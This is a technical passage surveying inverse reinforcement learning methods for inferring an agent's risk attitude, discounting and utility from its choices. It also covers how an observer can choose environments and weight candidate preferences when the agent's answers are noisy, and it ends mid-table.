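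Cheng and colleagues proved that any two different combinations of cost function, risk measure and discount factor have a separating environment. If the costs or risk measures differ, the observer can take the environment that separates them in the one-period problem and give the agent that same choice in every state. The agent's current choice then doesn't affect its later options, so the discount factor doesn't affect its behavior.

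If the candidates differ only in their discount factor g, the observer needs a choice between losses at different times. Suppose an agent has a toothache that causes a loss of 0.2 a day. It can live with the ache forever or see a dentist, who will end it but with a 50% chance of causing a loss of 1 the following day. Discounted to that following day, the ache's total loss is 0.2/(1 − g), which is 0.4 if g = 0.5 and 0.67 if g = 0.7. A risk-neutral agent treats the dentist's risk as a loss of 0.5, so it goes only if it is the more patient candidate, with g = 0.7.

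This design fails if the ache is so bad that even the less patient agent would accept a guaranteed cost of 1. Cheng and colleagues use a different design, in which the ache may also end by itself. The thresholds in their appendix contain algebra slips, but the design works whenever the daily cost plus the larger discount factor exceeds 1. That covers every case in which the simpler design fails, so the theorem holds.

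### Patience and the size of a reward

In the corridor, an agent may walk a long way because the far reward is large or because it is patient. The table compares a candidate with y = 3 and g = 0.8 to one with y = 2 and g = 0.9, with the near reward still worth 1.

| Corridor length | Far reward if y = 3, g = 0.8 | Far reward if y = 2, g = 0.9 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1.92 | 1.62 | Walks in either case |
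| 5 steps | 1.23 | 1.31 | Walks in either case |
| 6 steps | 0.98 | 1.18 | Walks only if y = 2, g = 0.9 |
| 8 steps | 0.63 | 0.96 | Takes the near reward in either case |

Changing the corridor's length does not always separate the candidates. A candidate with y = 2 and g = 0.85 walks corridors of up to 5 steps and refuses longer ones, and so does the candidate with y = 3 and g = 0.8. To separate these two, the observer can leave out the far reward, so that y doesn't affect the choice, and offer either one near reward now or two later, at steps 4 and 5. The immediate reward is worth 1 and the later pair is worth g³ + g⁴, which is 0.92 if g = 0.8 and 1.14 if g = 0.85, so only the more patient agent waits.

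A gamble could serve the same purpose, but the agent's choice would then also depend on its attitude to risk. Suppose the agent can take a 45% chance of the near reward now or get it for certain at step 5. Waiting is worth 0.41 if g = 0.8 and 0.52 if g = 0.85, so a risk-neutral agent gambles in the first case and waits in the second. But a slightly cautious agent with g = 0.8 may also wait. For example, if it averages over the worst 90% of outcomes, it values the gamble at only 0.39. An observer who knows neither the agent's patience nor its caution should therefore measure patience first, using certain outcomes.

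### Risk attitudes that spectral measures leave out

Spectral risk measures always give worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones, so they can't describe an agent that enjoys risk or cares only about how much outcomes vary. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in July, consider a much broader class. They assume that the losses are known and that only the attitude to them is uncertain. For losses that are never negative, the risk of X is

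ρ(X) = ∫₀^∞ H(P(X ≥ x)) dx.

For a spectral measure, H is the same function as before, which rises from 0 to 1 and never gets steeper. Liu and colleagues allow almost any function with H(0) = 0, including ones that fall. If H jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 0.05, the agent cares only about the loss at the 95th percentile. If H(p) = p − p², a guaranteed loss of any size has no risk, because the agent cares only about the spread of losses.

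Liu and colleagues proved that any two candidates in this class rank some pair of options in opposite order, unless one H is a multiple of the other or is zero everywhere. The proof uses the linearity of ρ in the quantile function Q. Because the candidates' formulas are not proportional, some smooth curve r(u) has a negative score under one and a positive score under the other. This curve may go up and down, so it may not be the quantile function of a real option. But if we add r to a steep enough straight line, both the line and the sum are quantile functions of real options. They differ by r, so the two candidates rank these options in opposite order.

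For example, suppose one candidate minimises expected loss and the other minimises CVaR at level 0.5, which is the average loss over the worst half of outcomes. The curve r(u) = 2u − 1.2 averages −0.2 over all outcomes but 0.3 over the worst half. One option has loss 3u, so its losses are spread evenly from 0 to 3. Adding r(u) gives a second option, with losses spread evenly from −1.2 to 3.8, where a negative loss is a gain. The second option has a lower expected loss, 1.3 against 1.5, but a higher average over the worst half, 2.55 against 2.25. The expected-loss candidate therefore prefers the second option, and the CVaR candidate prefers the first.

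A finite set of such questions is therefore enough for a finite list without duplicates, but some pairs disagree only by small margins. A bound in the paper implies that, for losses between 0 and 100, the margins by which two candidates prefer opposite options add up to at most 200 times the largest gap between their H functions. This bound is about 57 for CVaR levels of 0.1 and 0.14, but about 9 for levels of 0.86 and 0.9. If the agent makes small mistakes, the second pair could easily become hard to tell apart.

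An answer may also be hard to interpret without a list of candidates. Liu and colleagues give a sample question in which an investor chooses between two portfolios, each described by its loss at every tenth percentile. Linear interpolation between those points gives the following average losses.

| Outcomes the investor considers | Portfolio A | Portfolio B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.33 | 1.13 | B |
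| Worst 50% | 6.1 | 7.15 | A |
| Worst 10% | 11 | 9.75 | B |

The risk-neutral investor and the most cautious investor both choose portfolio B, while the investor in between chooses A. An observer who took choosing B as a sign of willingness to take risks would misjudge the most cautious investor.

### Utility functions and rewards already earned

*Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar et al., 2017) introduced this way of inferring risk attitudes from behaviour. A coherent risk measure takes the highest expected cost over a set of probability distributions, and spectral measures are a special case. Singh and colleagues extended the method in 2018 to agents that plan over more stages. Cheng and colleagues credit them with showing that the risk measure is identifiable in a one-period problem, under certain assumptions that include a known and strictly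 convex cost. The 2017 and 2018 papers use environments simpler than a Markov decision process, because chance events at each stage are the same whatever the agent does.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, use the economist's usual description of risk attitudes. Their agent has a fixed number of steps, T, and maximises the expected value of U(total reward), where the utility function U rises with the total. The agent is risk-neutral if U is a straight line, risk-averse if U flattens out, and risk-seeking if U gets steeper. As in the CVaR work, risk attitude makes no difference when nothing happens by chance, because the agent then takes the path with the largest total.

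The two models treat rewards that the agent has already earned differently. Suppose an agent can take 50 euros for certain or an even chance of 150 euros. If U is the square root, an agent that starts with nothing takes the 50, because √50 = 7.1 and half of √150 is 6.1. If it has already earned 1,000 euros, it takes the gamble, which has an expected utility of 32.8 against 32.4. An agent with a spectral risk measure would make the same choice in both cases, because adding a fixed sum to every outcome never changes its preference. An observer whose list includes both kinds of candidate can therefore separate them by changing what the agent earns beforehand.

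People seem to consider past earnings. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each point in a five-step problem with money rewards, and 10 gave answers that depended on how much they had already won. The sample is small and unusual, but the result means the observer should record the running total as well as the current state, because a policy that gives one action per state would hide this dependence.

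Lazzati and Metelli also show why one environment may not be enough, even if the reward is known. In one of their examples, four totals are possible, and two candidate utility functions differ only in the value they assign to a total of 0.75.

| Total reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| U₂ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

Action 1 makes all four totals equally likely, and action 2 gives a total of 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. Action 1 has the higher expected utility under both candidates. If action 2 instead gives a total of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is 0.60 under both candidates. The expected utility of action 1 is 0.51 under U₁ and 0.75 under U₂, so action 2 is now better under U₁, while action 1 is still better under U₂.

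With enough environments, the ambiguity disappears. Lazzati and Metelli proved that if the observer can set all the probabilities and rewards, and sees every deterministic optimal policy each time, U is fully determined once its scale is fixed by U(0) = 0 and U(T) = T. Their method is to offer a certain total against a gamble between a higher and a lower one, then adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. A gamble between 0 and T would be the obvious choice, but it is impossible to build, because both outcomes share the reward of the first step. The observer instead finds three indifference points:

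U(1.5) = aT + (1 − a)U(1),
U(1) = bU(1.5) + (1 − b)U(0.5),
U(0.5) = dU(1).

Here a, b and d are the probabilities of the higher total that make the agent indifferent. Solving the equations gives U(1), and one more gamble gives the utility of any other total.

If two utility functions differ, at least one of their indifference points differs, and the candidates choose differently at odds between the two points. An observer with a finite list of candidates therefore doesn't need to find exact indifference points or see every optimal policy. This still requires a known reward. Lazzati and Metelli leave learning the reward and the utility function together for future work.

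### Discounting that changes with delay

Everything so far assumes that each extra step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that many studies of people and other animals find that hyperbolic discounting fits better. Its simplest form gives a reward delayed by t steps the weight 1/(1 + t), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

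An agent that discounts this way may change its mind. In an example from the paper, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent prefers it to staying at home, which is worth 0. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and it would rather go home. What it does depends on how it handles this conflict.

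| Type of agent | How it decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Sticks to the plan it preferred at the start | Buys the membership and exercises |
| Naive | Expects to follow its plan, but chooses afresh each time | Buys the membership, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choice and plans around it | Goes home without buying |

The same reward and discount function therefore produce three different policies. An observer who is unsure of the agent's type should list each combination of reward, discount function and type as a separate candidate.

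The observer can separate hyperbolic from exponential discounting by adding the same delay to two options. Suppose an agent must commit in advance to either a reward of 1 or a reward of 2 that comes two steps later. With no delay before the smaller reward, a hyperbolic agent values the rewards at 1 and 2/3 and takes the smaller reward. If both rewards come two steps later still, it values them at 1/3 and 2/5 and takes the larger reward. An exponential agent never reverses its choice, whatever its discount factor, because the extra delay multiplies the values of both options by the same number. The three types of hyperbolic agent behave alike here because each makes only one decision.

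Skalse and Abate also warn about using the inferred reward for an agent with a different discount function. For example, an adviser might infer an impulsive client's reward from their behaviour, then use it to predict what the client would do if they were more consistent. The theorem covers resolute, naive and sophisticated agents that choose better actions more often but not always, in problems that must end within a fixed number of steps. If the two discount functions differ in how much they reduce a reward delayed by one step, then in almost any such environment, some reward function other than the true one fits the client's behaviour perfectly but gives the wrong policy under the new discounting.

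This can happen with ordinary potential shaping. In the earlier example with states A and B, the best policy under both r and r′ was to go to B and stay there when g = 0.8. If g falls to 0.5, that policy is still best under r, but the best policy under r′ is to go to A and stay there.

Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows the discount function. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) studies an investor whose discounting is also unknown and can vary over time, for example by giving extra weight to the years when a child is at college. At every moment, the investor decides how much to spend and what share of the remaining wealth to hold in stocks. The paper gives conditions under which the complete optimal policy determines both the utility functions and the discounting. An investor's choice of exact amounts can reveal much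 more than a choice between two options, but the observer has to know how the investor would act at every level of wealth, including levels that never occurred.

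## Choosing which environment to show next

If every pair of candidates has a separating environment, L − 1 environments are enough to find the true candidate. But the observer usually has many environments to choose from, and a poor choice wastes the agent's time. As Cheng and colleagues point out, an automated investment adviser can't ask a client hundreds of questions.

Most ways of choosing need a running score for each candidate. Cheng and colleagues base theirs on regret. In a single choice, a candidate's regret is the risk of the option the agent took minus the lowest risk available, both measured by that candidate's own standard. After several rounds, each candidate has a weight proportional to

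exp(−β × its total regret so far).

The number β sets how severely the observer penalizes regret. If the agent is exactly optimal, the true candidate never has any regret, so no other candidate can overtake it.

### Distinguishing power

The distinguishing power of an environment for two candidates is the first candidate's regret for the second's best choice, multiplied by the second's regret for the first's best choice. Liu and colleagues maximize this product, while Cheng and colleagues negate it and minimize the result. The text below uses the positive version.

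For example, one agent minimises CVaR at level k = 0.2 and another at k = 0.5. Option 1 gives a loss of 0.5 with probability 0.5, and option 2 gives a loss of 1 with probability q.

| q | Risks of options 1 and 2 if k = 0.2 | Risks of options 1 and 2 if k = 0.5 | Regret for the other's choice | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.48 | 0.5 and 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.175 | 0.5, 0.875 | 0.5, 0.35 | 0.375 and 0.15 | 0.056 |

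Both questions separate the candidates, and the two regrets add up to about 0.52 in each. But the second has more than five times the power, because it provides good evidence whichever candidate is true. In the first question, an agent with k = 0.2 takes option 1, which is only 0.02 worse than the best option under the other candidate. With β = 4 and equal starting weights, the observer would need 37 such answers to give the true candidate 95% of the weight, compared with 5 answers to the second question.

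If the agent never made mistakes, the observer could drop the contradicted candidate after one answer to either question. Power matters because real agents make mistakes, especially when two options are almost equally good. An agent with k = 0.5 could easily pick the wrong option in the first question.

Multiplying one candidate's costs by 10 also multiplies its power against every other candidate by 10, so the observer should first put all the candidates on a common scale. Even then, no environment distinguishes some pairs well. Liu and colleagues derived an upper bound on power that is proportional to the square of the largest gap between two candidates' H functions, which give the total weight on the worst outcomes. They therefore recommend a list of well-separated candidates.

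### Choosing at random

The simplest rule is to draw each environment at random. Cheng and colleagues proved that under this rule, if the agent is exactly optimal, the weight of the true candidate approaches 1 with probability 1.

The proof relies on regret changing continuously with the probabilities in the environment. If a false candidate has a regret of 0.15 in one environment, it has a regret of at least 0.075 in every environment close enough to that one. Separating environments therefore form whole regions rather than isolated points. In the example, any q between 0.1 and 0.25 separates the two agents when the probability p of the smaller cost is at least 0.5. Random draws repeatedly land in such a region, and each time the false candidate loses at least a fixed fraction of its weight relative to the true one.

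But these regions can be small. If the observer draws p and q uniformly between 0 and 1, about 10% of questions separate k = 0.2 from k = 0.5, and fewer than 4% separate k = 0.2 from k = 0.3. Many of these questions have little power to tell the candidates apart. If k = 0.2 is true, k = 0.3 is the only other candidate and β = 4, the observer needs about 240 random questions to give the true candidate 95% of the weight, but only 9 repetitions of the most powerful question.

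The proof also assumes that the observer draws from all possible environments. A fixed pool may contain no separating environment for some pairs of candidates, and then no number of draws from it would tell them apart.

### Three deliberate rules

Cheng and colleagues propose two rules based on distinguishing power. In the first, the observer finds the two candidates with the highest weights and picks the environment with the greatest power for that pair. In the second, the observer averages each environment's power over all pairs, counting pairs of likely candidates more heavily, and picks the environment with the highest average.

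Amin and Singh use a rule that ignores the size of the regrets. For each environment, the observer considers every policy that a surviving candidate could produce, including those that break ties in the least helpful way, and counts the candidates each policy would rule out. The observer then picks the environment that rules out the most candidates in the worst case.

The three rules can lead to different choices. Suppose four candidates have equal weights, and the observer breaks the tie by treating A and B as the leading pair. The columns for A to D show the risk of option 2 minus the risk of option 1 under each candidate, so a negative number means that option 2 is preferred under that candidate.

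| Question | A | B | C | D | Power for A and B | Average power | Candidates certain to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.017 | 1 |
| Y | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.027 | 2 |
| Z | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 1 |

The leading-pair rule picks X, the average-power rule picks Z, and the guaranteed-cut rule picks Y. For an exactly optimal agent, Y is the best of the three, because either answer removes half the list. X is a poor choice if the agent makes mistakes, since an agent of type C or D is nearly indifferent between the options and might choose almost at random.

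Cheng and colleagues leave open whether the observer can always find an environment like Y, which separates one group of candidates from all the others.

### Simulations with 36 candidates

Cheng and colleagues compared random choice with their two rules on the list of 36 candidates described earlier. The simulated agent was exactly optimal, and its preferences were on the list. In each of 25 runs, the observer used β = 4 and had a fixed pool of 500 environments, each with two options and three possible outcomes.

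Under all three rules, almost all the weight ended up on the true candidate. Random choice took up to 5,000 rounds. Both deliberate rules were much faster, and the leading-pair rule was slightly faster than the other. Learning was slower in a variation with more possible outcomes, but adding more options made no significant difference.

Cheng and colleagues ran a second set of simulations with agents that plan over an infinite horizon, using 36 candidates that also differed in their discount factors. Learning took longer, and random choice was again the slowest. The two deliberate rules were about equally fast, but the average-power rule gave more consistent results from run to run. They suggest that it was more consistent because the true candidate may not be in the leading pair early on. The true candidate has no regret, so it can be outside that pair only when several candidates tie for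 the lead.

The number of rounds depends heavily on β, with fewer needed when β is higher. Since the simulated agent never made mistakes, asking it the same question twice provided no new information, but the formula still reduced the false candidate's weight each time. Repeated questions were common under the leading-pair rule. In one run, the observer kept alternating between two environments because each question lowered the second-placed candidate's weight and let another take its place. The simulations are therefore better evidence about which rule is faster than about how many questions a client would have to answer.

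People may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them to stay consistent, so asking a client the same question ten times would give less evidence than the formula assumes.

A revised version of the paper reports satisfactory accuracy in simulations with fewer than 50 questions. Liu and colleagues say the method converges at an inverse square-root rate, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many questions. This kind of rate is typical of estimates of a continuous quantity, which suggests that it does not describe a choice from a finite list, where the weight on false candidates usually falls exponentially.

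Liu and colleagues keep a finite list of candidates and prove an exponential rate for their method. They use the leading-pair rule in most rounds, but in a small fraction they pick two candidates at random and ask the question that best separates them. This gives the true candidate repeated chances to recover if the agent's mistakes have pushed it out of the lead.

The proof counts only the evidence from these random rounds, so the guarantee is very weak for all but short lists. With 36 candidates there are 630 pairs. If 10% of rounds are random, a given pair comes up in only one round in 6,300 on average. For an agent that picks its preferred option at least 90% of the time, the bound gives no guarantee at 95% confidence until the observer has asked roughly 27 billion questions, whatever the learning rate. The method is probably far faster in practice, because the leading-pair rounds also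 provide evidence.

### How close the greedy rule comes to the best plan

An observer who always chooses the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most candidates looks only one round ahead. A better plan might start with an environment that removes few candidates but allows later ones to remove more. Amin and Singh proved that the advantage of such planning is limited.

The proof uses the fact that an experiment with a given result never removes more candidates later than it would have earlier, because the list of candidates only gets shorter. This property of diminishing returns is called submodularity. If the best possible plan is certain to remove M candidates in n experiments, then for any small e, the greedy rule is certain to remove at least M − e candidates in n × ln(M/e) experiments, rounded up.

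For example, suppose an ideal plan could always identify the true candidate on a list of 36 in six experiments. Here M is 35, and any e below 1 means all 35 false candidates are gone, so the greedy rule needs at most 22 experiments. This bound is well above six, but below the 35 experiments the observer might need when testing one pair at a time.

When rewards can take any value, Amin and Singh measure the cut by the volume of possible rewards it removes. The observer generally can't calculate the largest guaranteed cut exactly, so the observer samples some environments and some surviving rewards, then chooses the best environment in the sample. With a short list of candidate rewards and a fixed pool of environments, the observer can check every case.

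They tested the rule on mazes of 10 × 10 squares, in which the experimenter could change only the walls. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The observer's error was its largest mistake about the reward of any square. After the observer watched the agent in a single maze, its error was still above 5, even with the best of 100 mazes and the best setting of a standard method for choosing among the rewards that fit the agent's behavior. An error this large is too big to reliably tell the square with a reward of 10 from one with a reward of 1.

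In repeated experiments, Amin and Singh compared the greedy rule with choosing mazes at random from two distributions. In the first, each wall had a 50% chance of being present, so almost all the mazes had about half of the possible walls. In the second, each row and column had its own density of walls, which made the mazes more varied. They conclude that shrinking the set of possible rewards is an effective way to identify the true one.

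### Choosing the environment where ignorance costs most

The rules so far treat every difference between candidates as worth resolving. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) prioritizes differences that would lead to serious mistakes. In each round, the observer does the following.

1. For each environment, find the policy with the lowest expected regret, given the current probabilities of the candidates. If the candidates have the same discount factor, this is the optimal policy for their average reward.
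2. Pick the environment in which even this policy has the highest expected regret.
3. Watch the agent there, update the probabilities and repeat.

In the earlier choice between a common small cost and a rarer large one, suppose k = 0.2 and k = 0.5 are equally likely. This rule then selects q ≈ 0.143, whereas distinguishing power is highest at q = 0.175. The expected regret of the better option peaks at about 0.107 when q ≈ 0.143, where each candidate has a regret of 0.21 for the other's choice. It is 0.075 at q = 0.175 and 0.01 at q = 0.24.

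The two approaches differ more when the agent never reaches some states. In the corridor example, the two candidates disagree only at the side door, which neither would reach from the entrance. If the observer sums the products of regrets over all states, as Cheng and colleagues do, this environment has a distinguishing power of 0.11. But the expected regret from the entrance is zero, so the rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues gives the environment no priority, which is correct if the observer sees only the agent's path.

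The observer can also use the rule to decide when to stop. If the expected regret is zero in every available environment, then in each one the policy that is optimal for the average reward is also optimal for every remaining candidate. Finding out which candidate is true would therefore not improve any decision in those environments.

In one example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, an agent in a maze heads for the nearest of three goal squares and avoids lava. In a single maze, it would visit the same goal every time, so the observer could never locate the other two. After watching the agent in three mazes chosen by the rule, the observer had found all three goals and most of the lava. They also tested a version for large or continuous problems, including simulated robots. They found that choosing environments this way reduced the data needed and produced rewards that worked better when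 the environment changed.

### Spending a budget on environments and feedback

An observer may be able to ask for other kinds of feedback besides demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* considers three: comparing two paths, correcting a path, and stopping a robot partway through a task. When people answer without error, each kind imposes linear conditions on the reward, so the observer can combine them.

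The most useful kind of feedback depends on how much is available. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible rewards, because each one shows that the chosen actions are at least as good as all the alternatives along the way. A comparison, correction or stop gives only one condition. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections and then demonstrations, because a person can compare any two paths, including bad ones that no good demonstration would contain.

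The paper's method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), first selects environments greedily, so that each adds conditions on the reward that the others lack. It then selects low-cost feedback within those environments until the budget runs out. In tests, learners taught this way had much lower regret in new environments than learners whose teacher spread the same budget evenly.

HSCOT is designed for a teacher who knows the reward and wants to convey it efficiently. An observer who doesn't know the reward can't tell in advance which conditions a demonstration will produce. With a finite list of candidates, the observer could calculate these conditions for each one and plan for the average or the worst case, but would still lack some of the teacher's advantage.

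### Asking only one question

As the previous section explained, one menu of L options can separate L spectral risk measures if the losses are known, the agent is exactly optimal, and the observer is free to design the menu.

Cheng and colleagues' proof builds the menu step by step. It starts with two options that divide the candidates into two groups. It then takes a group with at least two members and replaces the option they prefer with two slightly different versions, so that some members prefer one and the rest prefer the other. The changes must be small enough that no candidate outside the group changes its choice. Repeating this gives each candidate its own option.

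Because of that restriction, the smallest margin between a candidate's favourite and another option at least halves with every split. A list of 36 needs 34 splits after the first two options, which leaves a margin less than a ten-billionth of the original, too small for any real client to distinguish. Other menus can have much larger margins. For example, the three-option menu in the previous section has a smallest margin of 0.2 with losses of up to 8. But the theorem does not guarantee a usable menu for a long list, and Cheng and colleagues leave open how to design good ones.

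### Limited control and computing costs

Observers can rarely set every probability in an environment. Cheng and colleagues give the example of learning from a safe driver, where the cars have to obey physical laws. Every rule above still works with a restricted pool of environments, but even the best one in the pool may not distinguish the candidates well.

A pool of environments is easier to search if the observer can set the transitions in each state independently, as when adding obstacles to individual squares. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an efficient approximate method for this case. Otherwise, the observer has to sample some of the environments and estimate the regret in each by simulation. The observer can also consider a new subset in every round, which suits a laboratory that builds environments as it goes.

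For agents that plan ahead, most of the computing time goes into finding each candidate's optimal policy in each environment. With 500 environments and 36 candidates, there are 18,000 policies to compute, and Cheng and colleagues computed them all before asking the first question. They defined regret at each state as the loss from departing from the best action once and then acting optimally, which can be calculated from the candidates' optimal values alone. Evaluating each observed policy over the whole future would have required further calculations.

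This preparation is impossible if the observer can vary the environment continuously, because each new environment requires solving every candidate's problem again. Cheng and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the values instead, but have not tested this.

Continuous searches have another difficulty when there are more than two options. A tiny change in the environment can switch a candidate's favourite to an option that is almost as good by its own standard but much worse by its rival's, which makes the distinguishing power jump. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues propose multiplying the rival's regret for a candidate's favourite by the candidate's margin between its favourite and its second choice, then adding the same product with the roles reversed. The margin is zero where the favourite changes, so the power no longer jumps there.

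## Updating belief when choices are noisy or partly observed

An observer who drops every candidate that a choice contradicts will drop the true one as soon as the agent makes a mistake. If the agent follows its preference 90% of the time, the true candidate has only a 35% chance of remaining after ten choices. A safer method keeps the whole list and gives each candidate a weight that changes with the evidence.

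### Bayes' rule and regret weights

Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that an agent with those preferences would have made the observed choice, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This requires a model of how the agent chooses. Bayesian work on IRL, including *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), usually assumes a soft-optimal agent. The probability of action a under candidate θ is then

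P(a|θ) = exp[−Φ(a, θ)/λ] / Σ_b exp[−Φ(b, θ)/λ],

where Φ(a, θ) is the candidate's regret for action a, λ is the temperature, and the sum covers all the available actions. Most papers use values instead of regrets, which gives the same probabilities because the value of the best action cancels.

The regret weights of Cheng and colleagues, exp(−β × total regret), keep the numerator of this formula, with β in place of 1/λ, but omit the denominator. This matters most for nearly indifferent candidates, for which regret is small whatever the agent does. Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies such a candidate's weight by about 1/2 after every choice between two options, so its weight falls relative to that of any candidate that gave the choice a higher probability. Under the regret formula, the factor is always close to 1, so the candidate's weight can't fall much relative to any other's.

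Regret weights can therefore favour the wrong candidate if the agent makes mistakes. In an earlier example, option 1 was a loss of 0.5 with probability 0.5, and option 2 was a loss of 1 with probability 0.24. Option 2 is worse by 0.5 for an agent that minimises CVaR at level 0.2, but better by 0.02 for one that uses level 0.5. Suppose the true level is 0.2 and the agent takes option 1 in 90% of rounds. The true candidate's regret averages 0.05 per round and the false one's averages 0.018, so the false candidate gains weight as the observer repeats the question.

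This happens whenever the agent makes mistakes more than about 4% of the time. If the probability of the larger loss is 0.175 instead of 0.24, the regrets are more balanced, and the weights favour the true candidate up to an error rate of about 29%. Cheng and colleagues' convergence proof assumes an exactly optimal agent. They suggested that regret weights might also be robust to mistakes, but their robustness depends on the questions.

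### What one answer is worth

Suppose the agent follows its preference with probability p on every question, however close the options are. When two candidates prefer different options, the agent's choice multiplies the odds in favour of the candidate that agrees with the choice by p/(1 − p). This factor is 9 if p = 0.9 and 1.5 if p = 0.6.

A mistake moves the odds by the same factor in the wrong direction, so the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true candidate rises on average by (2p − 1) × log[p/(1 − p)] per question. The average rise is 1.76 for p = 0.9 and 0.081 for p = 0.6. Going from even odds to 99 to 1 requires a total rise of log 99, or 4.6, which takes about 3 questions when p = 0.9 and 57 when p = 0.6.

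An observer who keeps asking until the odds favor either candidate by at least 99 to 1 needs slightly more questions, about 4 and 59 on average. The odds depend only on how many more answers agree with one candidate than with the other. At p = 0.9, a lead of two answers gives odds of only 81 to 1, so the observer needs a lead of three.

### The algorithm of Liu, Liu and Wei

Liu and colleagues designed their full algorithm for agents that make mistakes. It starts with equal weights and repeats these steps.

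1. With probability 1 − ε, pick the two leading candidates. Otherwise, pick two at random.
2. Ask the question with the greatest distinguishing power for that pair.
3. Multiply a candidate's weight by 1/(1 + e^(−κ)) if it prefers the option the agent chose, and by 1/(1 + e^κ) if it prefers the other.
4. Rescale the weights, and stop once the highest weight has settled.

The third step uses the soft-optimal formula with every regret replaced by 0 or 1, so near ties count as much as clear preferences. This discards some information but avoids the problem with regret weights in the earlier example. In the printed algorithm, the stopping rule mistakenly tests the weights before they are rescaled. The unscaled weights shrink towards zero whatever the agent answers, so the observer should test the rescaled weights instead.

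The number κ is the learning rate. After any number of questions, a candidate's weight is proportional to exp(−κ × the number of answers that contradict it). Changing κ therefore changes the observer's confidence, but not the order of the candidates or which pair leads, so apart from ties it doesn't affect which questions the algorithm asks.

If the agent follows its preference with probability p, the learning rate κ that matches Bayes' rule is log[p/(1 − p)]. When the observer knows only a lower limit on p, Liu and colleagues recommend using that limit in place of p, which minimises the worst-case expected penalty for inaccurate predictions. In practice they suggest κ = 0.2, which corresponds to a lower limit of 0.55 on p.

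This caution requires many more questions than necessary if the agent is reliable. With κ = 0.2 and an agent that is right 90% of the time, the observer needs a lead of 23 answers to report odds of 99 to 1, which takes about 29 questions instead of 4. Setting κ too high is more dangerous. An observer who sets κ = 2.2, the right value for p = 0.9, reports odds above 99 to 1 after a lead of three answers. If p is really 0.6, the correct odds at that point are only 3.4 to 1, and the observer will pick the wrong candidate 23% of the time.

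### The convergence theorem

Liu and colleagues assume that the true candidate is on the list, that no candidate is indifferent between the options in any question, and that the agent always has a probability of at least p > 1/2 of choosing the option it prefers. The question pool must also be able to separate every pair. Let w be the weight of the true candidate after m questions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

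1 − w ≤ (L − 1) × exp[−(2p − 1)κvm + 2κ√(2ma)].

Here v = 2ε/[L(L − 1)] is the chance that a round is random and draws one particular pair, and a = log[(L − 1)π²m²/(6δ)], where π is the mathematical constant, not a policy. The first term in the exponent grows faster than the second, so the total weight of the false candidates eventually falls exponentially.

The proof compares the true candidate with one rival at a time, using the logarithm of the ratio of their weights.

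1. If both candidates prefer the same option, the answer leaves the ratio unchanged. Otherwise, it raises or lowers the logarithm by κ.
2. A question that separates the two raises the logarithm by at least (2p − 1)κ on average. Other questions have no effect, so the true candidate never loses ground on average.
3. Random rounds alone produce a question for this pair with probability v, so the average rise per round is at least (2p − 1)κv.
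4. The actual rise can fall short of the average through bad luck. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random surprises is likely to stray, shows that the total shortfall is unlikely to exceed 2κ√(2ma).
5. Adding up the possible weights of all L − 1 rivals gives the bound.

The second step requires the agent to answer every question correctly with probability above one half, whatever its earlier answers. A client who misreads a question the same way each time breaks this condition, and repeating the question would then increase belief in the wrong candidate.

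### Why the guarantee is so much weaker than the simulations

In their simulations, Liu and colleagues used 19 candidates, with ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.2. There are 171 pairs, so a random round draws a given pair on average once in 17,100 questions. For 95% confidence and p = 0.9, the bound is uninformative until about 210 billion questions, because before then it does not rule out the false candidates having all the weight. For p = 0.6, the threshold is about 3.8 trillion. As before, the learning rate makes almost no difference, because both terms in the exponent are proportional to κ.

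Yet the simulated observer usually identified the true candidate within about 100 questions. The gap arises partly because the proof does not use the evidence from leading-pair rounds, as the previous section explained. If every question separated the true candidate from all its rivals, the same bound would become informative after about 250 questions.

The proof also allows for bad luck of up to 2κ in every round, even though a round that doesn't separate the two candidates can't change their ratio. This makes the required number of questions grow with the square of 17,100. Allowing for bad luck only in separating rounds would reduce that number to a few million. The theorem shows that the method eventually works, but it isn't useful for deciding how long a questionnaire should be.

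### Simulations at different noise levels

The candidates included the loss at a given percentile, CVaR, and the gap between high and low percentiles. Liu and colleagues built the questions from the past losses of 100 stocks in the S&P 500 index. In one comparison, the agent was right 90% of the time. The true candidate's weight approached 1 both under the algorithm and when the observer drew every pair at random, but the algorithm was faster and its results varied less.

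They also tried two soft-optimal agents and two with a fixed error rate.

| How the agent chose | True preference: minimise | Result |
|---|---|---|
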